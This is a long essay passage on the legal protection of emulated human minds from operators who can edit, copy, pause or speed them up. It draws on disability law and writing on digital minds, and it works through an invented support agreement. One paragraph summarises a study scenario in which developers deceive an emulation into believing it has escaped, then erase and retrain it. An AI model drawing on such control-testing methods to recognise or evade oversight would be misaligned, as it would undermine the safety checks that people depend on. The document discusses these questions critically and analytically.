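An operator can do great harm without lying or going against anyone's stated wishes. Suppose that when the translator first runs, she keeps five evenings a week free for her friends. She would give up two for a good reason, but no more. Over the next year, her operator offers her three edits and accurately describes the effects of each.

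The first change calms an emulated woman's dread of deadlines. The operator explains that she will probably take on more work and be content with three free evenings. She has been sleeping badly and agrees. The second change makes finishing a job more satisfying and will leave her content with one free evening. She now wants only three and is again willing to give up two, so she agrees. The third takes away her loneliness. She sees her friends so seldom that the feeling has become a nuisance, and she agrees again.

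| Edit | Free evenings she wants before it | Free evenings she wants after it | Does she approve at the time? | Would she have approved at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calms her dread of deadlines | 5 | 3 | Yes, it costs her two | Yes |
| Makes finished work more satisfying | 3 | 1 | Yes, it costs her two | No, one is four fewer than five |
| Removes her loneliness | 1 | 0 | Yes, it costs her one | No, none is five fewer than five |

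By the end, she works every evening, has no friends and says she has never been happier. She approved each edit beforehand and still approves of all three. Yet if the operator had offered her all three together on the first day, she would have refused immediately. An operator could produce this result without planning it, just by suggesting whatever seemed likely to please her and raise her output.

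With an independent record, a court or a supporter could compare each proposed edit with what she wanted before any edit had shaped her approval. The first edit would pass, but the second would fail because it leaves her with one free evening and her minimum was three. She agreed to less dread and three free evenings, not to let someone who would settle for one make the next decision. This is a reply to the objection that, because she chose the first edit freely, the person it produced has every right to choose the second.

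This test could also become oppressive. After ten years she may have discovered that she never much liked going out, and it would be absurd to hold her to five evenings because she wrote that in her first week. Wishes that change through experience must be able to replace the old ones. She could add a new statement to the record whenever an independent person confirmed that nobody had edited her since the last one, or that the edits were unrelated to the subject. The keeper of the record would also gain some power over her, since a false entry could discredit what she really wants.

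### Education, drugs and persuasion

An obvious objection is that many things change people's preferences, so if influence made approval worthless, nobody would ever have consented to anything. Teachers, advertisers, antidepressants and spouses all alter what people want. A lawyer who accepts one promotion after another can lose her friends just as the translator did, and no court will offer her a remedy. Even the translator's original wishes came from an upbringing that she never approved.

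One reply is that persuasion works through reasons, which a person can examine and reject, as a student does when she tells her teacher that an argument is bad. This is true and important, but it does not explain why we accept antidepressants, which do not work through reasons.

Leentjens and colleagues compare treatments by how much control the patient keeps. Patients can reduce or stop medication at any time, and they can ignore a psychotherapist's advice. Patients with a stimulator depend largely on their doctor to change its settings. An edited emulated person would have even less control, since she would need the operator's help to undo an edit and might no longer want to undo it. Control is not the only consideration, though, because people cannot choose to forget their education either.

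The best answer is that ordinary influences often fail. Suppose an argument for changing hosts convinces 80 per cent of the people whom the change would suit and 20 per cent of those whom it would not. If a court began by thinking there was a 50 per cent chance that the change suited the translator, learning that the argument had convinced her would raise this to 80 per cent. Her agreement is evidence because she might well have disagreed. Parents have enormous influence over their children, and frequently an interest in the result, yet their children still grow up to vote and marry against their wishes. The original translator was shaped by her history, as everyone is, but no one had been able to choose how she turned out.

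An edit differs from schooling or medication because it can directly and reliably produce the person's approval, whatever they were like before. It can also erase the person's memory of it, whereas people usually know that they have been to school or are taking tablets, and so do their friends. One company would also control the whole process, while other people hear from employers, relatives and newspapers that contradict each other.

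These are differences of degree. A sect that isolated and drugged its members could influence them almost as reliably as an edit could, and courts should be suspicious of signatures obtained that way from anyone. Some edits would be no more alarming than a medicine. If an edit corrected a fault in the translator's hearing, left her attitudes alone, appeared in a record she could consult, and came with a switch she could use herself, her ordinary consent should be enough.

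## Proposals for protecting emulated persons from their operators

An independent record would let a court find out what an operator had done to an emulated person. Most writers on the subject have instead proposed preventing mistreatment through encryption, moral duties, inspectors, competing security firms or new kinds of legal status. None of them starts from disability law, but several of their proposals work only if the emulated person already has legal capacity.

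### Owning the machine

Sandberg (2014) argued in *Ethics of brain emulations* that emulated persons should have strict privacy, and that the law should either protect the hardware they run on or let them own it, since it is in a sense their body. He suggested that encrypted simulation or tamper-resistant hardware might also help. Chomanski quotes these proposals.

Treating the translator's computer as her body would protect her better than merely letting her own it. As its owner, she could sell it, and her creditors might be able to take it if she fell behind with the electricity bill, whereas they could not repossess part of her body. Someone would still have to supply the power and cooling.

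An encrypted simulation would keep the translator's mind unreadable even while the computer was running it. An engineer who opened the files could not make her fonder of the company, because he could not tell which part to change. But he could still delete the files, copy them in encrypted form, stop the machine or restore last month's version. Some tamper-resistant hardware protects its contents by erasing them when anyone opens the case, which here would mean erasing her files. Somebody must also hold the encryption key. If the operator holds it, the encryption would not protect her from it, and if only she holds the key, nobody can repair her once she is too damaged to use it.

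Chomanski objects that the people who would make and enforce these protections are as fallible as the people we do not trust with emulated persons. This is true of every law, including any that his own proposal would need. The protections should be judged by how many people have to fail at once before an emulated person is harmed. A technician acting alone can edit an unprotected file, but if a separate firm holds the key, he needs an accomplice at that firm.

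Technical protection also depends on how secure computers can be. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) link the risks of emulation to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security, and to whether people can enforce property rights in processor time. They tentatively favour developing emulation openly, with free software, but only if the computers that run it can be kept secure. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, they think openness may be more dangerous.

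### The obligations of a god

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, consider what the maker of a mind owes it. They imagine a robot with human-level intelligence that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to run. After a couple of years, its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, he calls it ungrateful and says it owes him its existence.

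Schwitzgebel and Garza compare him to Ana and Vijay, who have a son and decide on his ninth birthday that they would rather have a boat. They kill him painlessly and argue that he had eight happy years he would otherwise have missed. Almost anyone would find this monstrous. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that whoever creates such a mind becomes responsible for its welfare, as does anyone who buys and launches it or takes it over from a previous caretaker. A company that acquired the translator's operator would therefore be responsible for the translator's welfare, even if it had never asked for her.

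They compare this responsibility to that of parents, employers and gods. They think the comparison to an employer is usually too weak, and the comparison to a god may be the best one for someone with profound control over a mind's features and surroundings. Such a person probably has to ensure that the minds in their care do not suffer needlessly.

This duty could be dangerous if the operator can edit the emulated person. If the translator is lonely, the easiest way to end her suffering is to edit out the loneliness, and an operator could do that with a clear conscience. The duty brings back the best-interests standard, because parents and gods are supposed to do what is good for those in their care.

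Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, partly answer this worry by adding that creators must not overcontrol what they create. In one example, a conscious space probe's first thought on waking is to dive into the Sun for science, and it enjoys every moment. A second probe grows up among robot parents, goes to school, considers other careers and eventually chooses the same mission. The second probe chose more freely, even though the two may differ only in their memories.

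Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that designers give such minds a proper sense of their own worth, and time to explore and change their values. An emulated person, with decades of human life behind her, starts out much like the second probe, and an operator who edited her to love overtime would make her more like the first. The proposal is weak on enforcement, because its policies are guidelines that allow exceptions, and an operator that ignores them faces no penalty. In the earlier paper, Schwitzgebel and Garza say that a society could regulate the treatment of artificial minds, and that people who knowingly accept harmful policies share the blame, but they do not design the regulations.

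Even a company that took its duties seriously might keep editing its emulations, because the public could demand it. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) imagines a company that builds an emulation, Emma, from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make sure she is safe, the company tricks her into believing she has escaped and watches what she does. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tries again. It also makes her hold its values as deeply as if they were her own and gives her an aversion to reflecting on them. One stage of this process lasts about ten million years for Emma, while just under two years pass in the outside world.

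Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay creating minds like Emma's until they can resolve these ethical problems. Delay would keep others from ending up in her position, but it would not help an emulated person who was already running. Emma's operator could also argue that it must be able to alter her mind to keep other people safe, an argument that no guardian of the bus driver ever had.

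### Balthasar in three worlds

Chomanski uses a thought experiment about a genie and an implant to argue that the right institutions matter more than individual ethics. Its details rule out easy answers. Balthasar chooses one of many frozen embryos that would otherwise never develop, and the child will have a high chance of a decent life. The implant is undetectable, indestructible and faultless, and only Balthasar can control it, which he does from a distance. The genie disappears once he answers and sets no further conditions on what he does. If he refuses, the embryo loses its only chance to develop.

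The story raises one question about Balthasar, whether he may accept, and another about the genie, whether anyone may set up rules that give a person such power. Chomanski answers both for different populations:

- **Everyone is just.** Balthasar may accept and the genie may offer, and nobody needs to vet Balthasar or watch him.
- **Almost everyone is selfish and many enjoy cruelty.** Both would be wrong. Inspectors would not help, since they would be as cruel as Balthasar.
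- **People are as they are.** Most are mainly self-interested, a few are saints and a few are sadists. The answer is unclear, but it depends largely on what people can be expected to do with the power.

He concludes that, in the real world, the child is safe only if protecting it serves the interests of both Balthasar and whoever supervises him. He rejects a complete ban on emulation because it would forgo any benefits and might create a black market run by unscrupulous people.

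The first case seems too easy. Even if a perfectly just Balthasar never touched the controls, his grown child still could not remove the implant and might reasonably mind living with it. But the argument depends only on the claim that ordinary people with such power will sometimes abuse it, which is hard to deny.

### Licences, inspectors and review boards

The obvious safeguards are institutions that license the people who create emulated persons, inspect their work and punish abuse. Chomanski looks at how comparable schemes have fared, beginning with the philosopher Hugh LaFollette's proposal that parents should need a licence. Christopher Freiman has objected that politics, rather than evidence about good parenting, often decides how states regulate parents. Chomanski expects the same problem with emulation, because companies will try to capture the licensing office if there is money or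 prestige in emulation.

He draws on child protection to assess inspection and punishment. He cites a 2018 article by Russell and colleagues for several studies in which mandatory reporting and official investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. He also cites anecdotes from the Parental Rights Foundation about officials abusing their position. Children usually have parents who love them, whereas a company is unlikely to care much about the people on its servers.

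John Basl has suggested that artificial minds may suffer because no ethics board oversees research on them, unlike research on people and many animals. Chomanski replies that nobody has shown that these boards work. Todd Zywicki is very critical of their record, and other researchers have found no workable criteria for judging the boards.

This evidence is weaker than Chomanski needs. Even if investigations do not improve children's lives on average, abolishing them could still do harm, because some parents may behave better knowing that an investigation is possible. Researchers' lack of a way to measure review boards does not show that the boards fail. The anecdotes come from an advocacy group. Still, two committees did approve brain surgery on John Doe in Michigan, and Chomanski says he is not offering an exhaustive critique. His better argument is that under each of these schemes a single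 body protects the emulated person, and she cannot go elsewhere if it protects her badly.

### Security for sale

Chomanski's own solution is a market in protection. Emulated persons who work would spend some of their income on protection, and firms would compete to sell it to them. Each firm would have a reason to watch how its rivals' customers were doing, since anyone badly protected might switch. Firms might also discover secret laboratories, perhaps by monitoring energy use. Chomanski would also let emulated persons choose their citizenship, so that countries would compete for their taxes by treating them well. He calls these ideas schematic.

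The scheme assumes that emulated persons can earn money, make contracts and leave. Suppose the translator earns 4,000 euros a month, pays 3,000 for hosting and could hire a protection firm for 300. If no other company can run her, her operator could raise its price to 3,900 and leave her with 100. It could also copy her and offer the copy's services more cheaply than hers. An emulated person who had been paused or badly damaged would earn nothing when she most needed protection.

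Earning money is possible without legal capacity. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, reports that some writers on AI have revived the Roman *peculium*, an arrangement under which a slave had no legal personality but could act as more than his master's agent. A slave might trade successfully for years with the *peculium*, a fund that still legally belonged to his master, who could take it back.

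A contract with the protection firm, however, would require the translator to have legal standing, so that the firm could owe her something, and legal agency, so that her signature could bind her and the firm. Without both, only her operator, as her owner, could hire the firm, and it would then work for the operator who paid it. Chomanski says that emulated cats and dogs would probably be unable to make contracts, but he does not explain why the law would treat an emulated human differently.

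Leaving also requires legal capacity. If the translator is property, moving her to another host without the operator's consent is theft, even if she wants to go. Even if she is a person, her operator can ignore her decision to leave, as the director at Pastra ignored Stanev's, unless that decision has legal effect. She can choose a new citizenship only if she can be a citizen. A new citizenship may also do little for her if the computer stays in a country whose courts regard her as equipment, and the operator chooses where the computer is kept.

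A market therefore cannot replace a law on legal capacity, because it can work only once such a law exists. It also has a weakness that the law would not fix. Firms compete for dissatisfied customers, but an operator that can edit the translator can make her satisfied. If a rival firm discovered the edit and told her about it, she might sincerely ask the firm not to contact her again.

Chomanski notes that if people survive the scanning process as themselves, they could hire a protection firm beforehand, so that later edits could not affect the agreement. For emulated animals, he suggests letting outsiders sue abusive creators and keep part of the damages. This would also suit a paused human emulation, who cannot instruct a lawyer either. He admits that people who profit from lawsuits may want the abuse to happen, and suggests that companies insuring the creators might help limit this. Countries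 might also define abuse more and more narrowly to attract research.

### The right to challenge

Republican political philosophers such as Philip Pettit hold that people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them, and that those subject to power must be able to challenge how others use it. Chomanski considers a version of this view in which citizens can contest the policies that protect emulated persons. He does not rule this out, but he doubts that citizens would bother. Most voters know little about even basic policy, since learning about it takes time and a single vote changes almost nothing, and they may not care much about emulated persons.

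This is a fair doubt about human voters, but the translator is in the operator's power and would follow hosting law very closely because her life depends on it. Giving her a vote raises another problem. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a being that divides into a million copies on 1 November, votes a million times the next day and merges again on the third. An operator could do the same with a loyal employee.

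However, emulated persons could challenge their operators in court instead of through elections. A lawsuit needs only one complainant, and courts can also review cases that nobody has brought, as some of the dissenting judges wanted in Stanev's case. The republican answer is more promising in this form than in the one Chomanski considers. It would give the translator a court to complain to, but no way of noticing an edit.

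### Person, company or beneficiary

Kamil Muzyka's article *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities* (2014) discusses the legal implications of granting personhood to emulated humans. In an earlier essay, *The Right to be Uploaded* (2013), he describes three possible statuses for an emulated person. As property, she could be frozen, rewound or erased at will. With some rights but no personhood, she would be protected from harmful alterations, much as the law protects livestock. As a full person, she could own property, marry and run a company.

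Muzyka also asks how the law should treat an emulated person whose original is still alive. One option is to treat her as an adolescent for three to five years, during which the original must sign most of her legal acts. If the original dies in that time, an appointed representative takes over. With the scanning methods described earlier, the original would always be dead, so every emulated person would start out needing a representative's signature for most of her legal acts. Stanev lived under much the same rule, which did not help him.

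Muzyka wonders, in a single sentence, whether the law should treat emulated persons as people with disabilities, because they need prosthetics to function, or as ordinary people, because they would surpass others in strength and endurance. This comes closer to the disability comparison than anything else written about emulation, but he is thinking of robotic bodies and does not discuss who controls the computer.

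Recent proposals mostly concern artificial intelligence, and their designers often worry more about harm by AI than harm to it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate and assign as needed. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and maritime law lets a court arrest a ship when its owner is out of reach. Similarly, an AI system that outlived its owner could be held responsible for harm it caused, and a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software.

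This flexibility is useful for ownerless software but would be alarming for the translator, because arresting her software would imprison her, possibly over an unpaid hosting bill. Leibo and colleagues also hold that a community confers personhood rather than discovering it, so her rights would depend on whether other people found them worth granting.

Chesterman distinguishes between granting legal personality because it is convenient and granting it because the being deserves it. He thinks neither ground justifies granting it to AI today, partly because manufacturers could shift the blame for accidents onto a machine that owns nothing. An emulated person who really was a person would meet the second ground, so his reasons for waiting would not apply to her. However, according to a reader's comment on *The Stakes of AI Moral Status*, Idaho and Utah have laws that rule out legal personhood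 for artificial intelligence. Such a law could exclude the translator if a court considered a copied human mind artificial.

A company could offer a way around the problem. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) describes a "proxy agency", a European limited company that an AI system directs and that acts for it in law. Through one, the translator could rent processor time, hire a lawyer and perhaps own her hardware. The company would still exist if she were paused, so its human officers could sue the operator even then. But she could not own the shares herself, and whoever did could normally replace those officers. If her operator owned the shares, she would have to negotiate with it through a company it controlled.

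A trust would avoid giving the operator control of her savings. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) discusses pet trusts as an imperfect model for leaving money to an AI. The hotel owner Leona Helmsley tried to leave 12 million dollars to her dog, Trouble, and a judge cut the sum to two million. The woman whose brain was scanned could leave money in trust to pay for the translator's hosting, with a trustee independent of the operator. Unlike a dog, the translator could challenge her trustee if the law let her sue.

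*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) more modestly suggests minimum standards for the kinds of digital mind that anyone may create. Sentient ones would have to be able to state their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and express a wish to leave their circumstances. These standards would stop an operator from editing the translator to make her content, provided that someone could detect the edit. They would not require anyone to act on her wish to leave. Jenny Hatch made her own wish to leave very clear, but she still needed a court order to live with her friends.

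## A support agreement for an emulated person, worked through

A support agreement could oblige people to act on an emulated person's wishes without making her wait for a judge, as Jenny Hatch had to. The simplest way to find out how well it would work is to draft one and apply it to some decisions. The following case and everyone in it are invented.

Edda Lorenz is the translator from the earlier examples. She reasons as well as she did before the scan and runs at human speed on machines owned by a company called Kessel. She earns 4,000 euros a month and pays Kessel 3,000 of it. Her supporter is Paul Wirth, a human friend who used to edit her translations. Her monitor is Birgit Aalto, a retired notary whose wages come from a public fund, so Kessel cannot stop them.

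The legislature has given emulated persons full legal capacity and made the agreement's terms binding on operators. Without such a statute, an agreement between Edda and Paul would bind only them, and Kessel could ignore it.

### The terms

| | Term | Taken from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edda keeps full legal capacity and may do alone anything that Paul may help her with | British Columbia, section 36, without its condition that the adult be capable |
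| 2 | Paul explains, collects information and passes on her decisions. He may act in her place only while she is paused | Texas support agreements; for pauses, advance directives |
| 3 | Kessel may not make hosting depend on whether she has a supporter | British Columbia, section 3.1 |
| 4 | Nobody whom Kessel employs or pays may be her supporter or monitor | British Columbia, section 5, without the exception for relatives |
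| 5 | Birgit may visit at any reasonable time and talk to Edda on a machine that Kessel does not control | British Columbia, section 20 |
| 6 | Birgit keeps a record outside Kessel, which must send her its logs | British Columbia, section 16, which makes representatives keep records |
| 7 | Edda can dismiss Paul by saying so | PO-Skåne in Sweden |
| 8 | Kessel makes no edit unless she agrees beforehand, on Birgit's machine | The Committee's rule on consent; the Dutch patient who answered with his stimulator off |
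| 9 | Edda writes instructions for pauses and names the person who confirms that one has begun | The Committee's rule on advance directives; British Columbia, section 15 |
| 10 | Anyone may object to a public official, who can investigate and go to court | British Columbia, sections 30 and 31 |

In British Columbia, a representative loses her authority when a required monitor dies or resigns. This makes sense where the main risk comes from the representative. But if Birgit resigned, the same rule would end Paul's authority and leave Kessel free to act. Edda's agreement therefore suspends Kessel's powers instead. Kessel must keep her running, but it may not edit, copy or move her until she has a new monitor.

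Another rule, section 18, would give Paul too much access to information. It gives a representative the same right as the adult to information within his area of authority. Edda has a right to her own files, which are her mind, so Paul could have her mind read. The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires supporters to respect the privacy of the people they help. The agreement lets Paul see what Kessel has done to Edda's files, but not what is in them.

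Kessel will complain about the cost of moving her to another machine for an hour's conversation. The Committee accepts disproportionate cost as a reason to refuse a reasonable accommodation, such as altering a courthouse, but not as a reason to refuse support in exercising legal capacity. The state has the duty to provide that support, so it should provide Birgit's machine.

### Four decisions

Each decision starts from the same position, with Edda running at Kessel and the agreement in force.

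| Decision | Who must know | Who decides | Evidence kept outside Kessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a repair | Edda, Paul, Birgit and an independent engineer | Edda | Kessel's account of the fault and the edit, the engineer's opinion, and Edda's answer |
| Moving to another host | Both hosts, Paul and Birgit | Edda | Proof that her files arrived unaltered, and Kessel's signed statement that it has deleted its own |
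| A pause for maintenance | Edda, Paul and Birgit, a week ahead, or within an hour in an emergency | Edda chooses the time; in an emergency, Kessel decides | Start and end times from an outside clock, and proof that her files did not change in between |
| Being copied | Edda, Paul and Birgit beforehand, and the copy as soon as she starts | Edda, until the copy starts; then each for herself | The time, place and purpose of the copying, and how many versions are running |

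### A repair she does not want

Kessel tells Edda that she has a fault. Its engineers think that a value that controls how her neural connections strengthen has drifted since the winter, and that this has made her irritable. Edda thinks she is irritable because Kessel has raised its prices. Both could be true. Paul finds an independent engineer, who reports that the drift is real but small and that he cannot tell whether it affects her mood. Edda refuses the repair, and Kessel has to leave her as she is.

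Kessel's best argument is that nobody should trust a faulty mind's refusal of repair. Bulgarian doctors and Spanish judges reasoned similarly about Stanev and Damaso, so the agreement forbids Kessel to use Edda's refusal as evidence of the fault. But some faults would damage her judgement, so while she is well, Edda can list the kinds of damage she would want Kessel to repair even if she objected at the time. British Columbia allows a similar instruction for health care. It also requires any agreement that takes effect on a future event to specify who will confirm the event and how, and Edda names the independent engineer to confirm it. The Committee would probably dislike Edda's advance instruction, because it lets her earlier decision override a later one.

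Kessel might get around her refusal by including the repair in an update to the software that all its customers run on. The agreement therefore has to cover any change that affects how she thinks, whatever Kessel calls it. Finding out whether an update does so may require running a copy of her on the new software, and the copy might not want to be used as a test. Kessel could also leave her on the old software but stop maintaining it, so that staying on it would slowly become dangerous. She would then need enough notice to find another host.

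A secret edit would be harder to deal with. A program can compute a file's fingerprint, a short code that almost certainly changes if anything in the file does. But Edda's files change constantly as she learns and remembers things, so a new fingerprint does not show that anyone has edited her. An auditor could take the version of her that Birgit saved a month ago, feed it everything Edda has seen and heard since, and check whether it ends up the same as the current Edda. If the software is fully predictable, any difference would reveal interference. At 100 times human speed, the check would take about seven hours.

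The test would make another version of Edda live through the whole month as she did, including the bad days, and somebody would then have to decide what to do with that version. It would be kinder to use hardware that automatically logged every change made to Edda from outside, provided that Kessel had not built it.

### A cheaper host

A second company, Tarn, offers to run Edda for 2,600 euros a month, which would save her 4,800 euros a year. Paul reads both contracts and finds that Tarn's allows it to slow its customers down at busy times. Edda accepts this and decides to switch. A supporter is plainly useful for this kind of decision, as he would be to anyone changing banks.

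The move takes four steps:

1. Kessel pauses Edda, and Birgit takes a fingerprint of her files.
2. Kessel sends the files to Tarn, where Birgit checks that the fingerprint is the same.
3. Tarn starts her, and she talks to Paul and Birgit.
4. When she has confirmed that she is well, Kessel deletes its files.

If Kessel deleted Edda's files before the transfer was complete, a failed transfer would kill her. Deleting them afterward is safer, but it leaves a paused version at Kessel for perhaps an hour, and if anyone starts it, there will be two Eddas. Edda cannot complain about a stalled move while she is paused, so Paul may instruct a lawyer to have her started. British Columbia similarly lets representatives instruct lawyers.

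Matching fingerprints prove that nobody altered her on the way to Tarn, but not that Kessel made no changes the night before. Kessel's signed statement that it has deleted its copies of her files mainly gives her grounds to sue if another copy turns up. The agreement also forbids Kessel to withhold her files over an unpaid bill, because that would give it the same power over her that the home at Pastra had over Stanev when it kept his identity papers. These protections do not help her if Tarn's machines cannot read Kessel's files.

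### Six hours on a Sunday night

Kessel has to replace some cooling equipment and wants to stop Edda for six hours. She chooses a Sunday night, when no client will need her. She won't experience the pause, and if Kessel restarts her on time, it will disrupt her less than a night's sleep would.

But if the part doesn't arrive, the six-hour pause could become three weeks. Kessel would lose Edda's fee but would also spend much less on her, because a paused person needs storage and hardly any computing. Edda's instructions take effect after 24 hours. Birgit confirms that Edda is still paused, and Paul can then go to court to have her restarted. Legal deadlines that run against Edda, such as the time for answering a lawsuit, stop until she is back. The agreement also has to state that a pause is not a death, because in British Columbia an agreement ends when the adult dies, and Kessel might argue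 that Paul had lost his powers just when Edda needed him to use them.

All this depends on someone noticing that Edda is missing. Kessel could run a copy of her to answer her letters. The copy might believe that she was Edda and that the maintenance had gone well, and Paul could not tell the difference by questioning her, because she would have all of Edda's memories. Birgit would have to inspect Kessel's machines and count the emulated persons running on them.

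### At ten and a hundred times human speed

So far Edda has run at the same speed as Paul, but her operator can change her speed. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Whole brain emulation* explains that moving an emulation to a faster computer, or giving it more processor time, changes how fast it thinks. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, running twice as fast takes about twice the computing power and costs about twice as much, while the memory needed stays about the same. If Kessel ran Edda ten times faster, she could do ten times the work in a calendar month, but legal procedures would still take as long as they do now.

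| What Edda is waiting for | Ordinary time | Her time at 10 times human speed | Her time at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| An emergency officer's answer | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours | 25 hours |
| Paul's reply | 6 hours | 2.5 days | 25 days |
| A court's review | 30 days | 300 days | About 8.2 years |
| A six-monthly review like Damaso's | 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |

At 100 times human speed, Edda would experience a six-hour wait for Paul's reply as 25 days, though six hours is a good response time for a friend with a job. If he then spoke to her for ten seconds, the sentence would last nearly 17 minutes for her. To have a conversation, she would have to slow down to his speed, and for each hour they talked she would lose 99 hours in which she could have been working. Even if nobody told her to stop consulting him, she would probably do so less and less.

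Birgit would have even more difficulty. To visit once in every 30 days of Edda's life, she would have to come every three days if Edda ran at 10 times human speed, and about every seven hours, day and night, at 100 times, which no retired notary could do. Another emulated person could keep up by running at Edda's speed on a different company's machines, but she would depend on her own operator.

These delays make it unsafe to rely on a court for the first protection. An edit may take less than a second, and at 100 times human speed Edda could live with the result for eight years before a judge ruled on it. The statute should therefore impose a standstill as soon as Edda, Paul or Birgit objects, without anyone having to apply for it. Until someone decides the dispute, Kessel may not edit, copy, move or delete her. For important changes, the system should also require a key that Birgit's office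 holds, because a rule alone will not stop a technician from making the change.

A standstill helps only if Edda's present situation is bearable. If Kessel had cut her off from everyone she knew, a 30-day standstill at 100 times human speed would mean eight years alone. She needs to be able to slow herself to human speed at once, without asking permission, so that she waits 30 days like everybody else. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports, under the name "time-rate rights", a related question raised by the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg about whether an emulated person has a right to live in real time so as to take a proper part in society. For Edda, such a right could also determine whether going to court is any use. Kessel could not object to the expense, because running her more slowly takes less computing.

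She has to be the one who chooses her speed. If Kessel controlled it, the company could punish her for complaining by slowing her down until she missed her deadlines, which could ruin her as a translator. It could also speed her up so that a month's wait lasted eight years for her. When she cannot choose because she is damaged or out of contact, human speed is the sensible default.

The agreement should also specify whether each time limit runs on calendar time or on Edda's own time. *The subject in subjective time* criticizes writers on ethics for rarely discussing the difference between experienced and ordinary time, and for mostly just asserting, when they do, that experienced time is what matters. That view may be right about suffering, but it would make bad law if a court applied it to everything. Suppose Kessel has to give Edda 60 days' notice before it stops hosting her. If the notice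 were counted in her own time at 100 times human speed, it would run out in less than 15 hours, before any other company had answered her letter asking for hosting. Notice periods should therefore run on calendar time, because other people have to act before the notice ends. A limit on how long a court order may restrict her should run on her own time, because she is the one living under the order, and a one-year order like Jenny Hatch's would otherwise last a century for her.

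### A second Edda

Kessel could also meet the demand for translations by copying Edda. Edda asks what work the copy would do, where she would run and whether she could keep in touch with Edda's friends. Edda likes the answers and agrees. When the copy starts running, she remembers agreeing and decides to call herself Karin.

The io9 article's author proposed in 2010 that human-like emulations should have the right to choose whether to copy themselves. He later added that the law might need to stop people from enslaving their own copies. Edda needs that right, but it has to be limited to protect Karin, her copy. Edda's consent allowed Kessel to start Karin, but it gives neither of them any authority over Karin afterwards. If Kessel had proposed a copy who would work for a week and then be deleted, Edda's signature could not have bound the copy to accept deletion, even though the copy would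 remember signing.

If Edda's support agreement does not pass to Karin, Karin starts life at Kessel with no monitor and no supporter. At 100 times human speed, she would spend four days like that in the first hour. If the whole agreement passes to her, Paul becomes responsible for a second person without being asked. British Columbia does not allow this, because a representative there must sign the agreement before using his authority and, for everyday agreements, must also complete a certificate.

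The terms that bind Kessel should apply to Karin from her first moment, because she depends on Kessel exactly as Edda does. She should also have Birgit as a temporary monitor. But support depends on trust between two people, so Paul should become her supporter only if both of them want it. Soon after Karin starts, Birgit asks her, on the machine outside Kessel's control, whether she wants Paul, and Karin says she would rather have her cousin.

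This causes less trouble than one might expect, because Edda and Karin are two people and neither can veto the other's choice of supporter. Edda keeps Paul, and Karin chooses her cousin. But Paul still knows what Karin told him about herself when she was Edda. If the two women quarrel, he should keep that information to himself, and he should not advise Edda on any matter where it would be useful against Karin. If both women had wanted Paul, he could have helped them both until their interests conflicted. At least one of them would then have had to find someone else for that dispute.

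Edda and Karin might well quarrel over money. Edda had 60,000 euros in savings, which Karin remembers earning. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg asks whether copies should start with equal shares of the original's property, and what should happen with inactive backups. Equal shares would give each woman 30,000 euros. That seems fair between the two of them, but it would be dangerous as a general rule, because Kessel could secretly make nine copies and reduce Edda's share to 6,000. An operator that copies someone without permission should have to pay for the copy's support.

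If the original agrees to be copied, she can decide beforehand how to divide her property. Edda has a reason to be fair, since Karin will remember writing the terms and will have to live with them. Backups should get nothing unless someone starts them. Otherwise, Edda would lose half her savings by taking the sensible precaution of making one. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, caution that simply applying current human norms to digital minds will not always be appropriate. Property law is an example, because it has never had to deal with two people who both remember earning the same money.

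The arrangement could fail completely if Kessel copied Edda without telling anyone. Chomanski is somewhat reassured that creating emulations would require many staff and a lot of resources, which makes secrecy difficult. This may be true of scanning a brain and getting the first version to run, but copying a file that already works might take only one employee and a spare machine.

### Does she need a supporter at all?

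Edda could object to most of this. She reasons as well as Paul does and knows far more about running on a computer. She needs Kessel to have less power, and a friend who explains contracts does not reduce it. Calling Paul her supporter may also lead banks and judges to doubt her judgement. Banks in the Dominican Republic made blind customers bring witnesses, even though the customers understood what they were signing. A law that made Edda bring Paul to every signing would insult her in the same way.

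Paragraph 19 of General Comment No. 1 largely answers this objection. There, the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that some disabled people want only legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and may not wish to use their right to support. Edda can accept legal capacity and decline support. Nobody may then treat her contracts as doubtful because she signed them alone, and terms 1 and 3 of her agreement would protect her against an operator that tried.

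If she dismisses Paul, terms 2 and 7 no longer apply, because they cover his role and how she can end it. The other eight remain, though she would need Birgit or a lawyer to act for her during a pause. But she has dropped the support that gives supported decision-making its name. She keeps legal capacity that no test can remove, and the duties the agreement places on Kessel. She could defend those duties without mentioning disability, much as tenants can defend limits on what a landlord may do.

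The Committee's account of what support is for also fits Edda badly. One aim of support is to build people's confidence and skills so that they can manage with less of it later, if they wish. Edda may learn to read hosting contracts without Paul, but no amount of practice will let her check from inside Kessel's machines whether Kessel has edited her.

Even so, she would be unwise to dismiss Paul just because of the label "supporter". Company directors employ lawyers, and nobody concludes that the directors cannot think. Paul is also useful however well she reasons, because Kessel cannot edit his memory of what she tells him, and he will notice if she stops telephoning. If "supporter" sounds wrong, the statute could call him her agent or her outside contact.

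Paragraph 19 creates a difficulty, because Kessel could edit her into declining support. If she could waive the whole agreement, one successful edit would remove every obstacle to the next. She should be free to dismiss Paul at any time, after which Birgit checks the logs and asks her about it once, on the outside machine. But she should not be able to waive Kessel's duties, just as a factory worker usually cannot waive the requirement for a safety guard on a machine.

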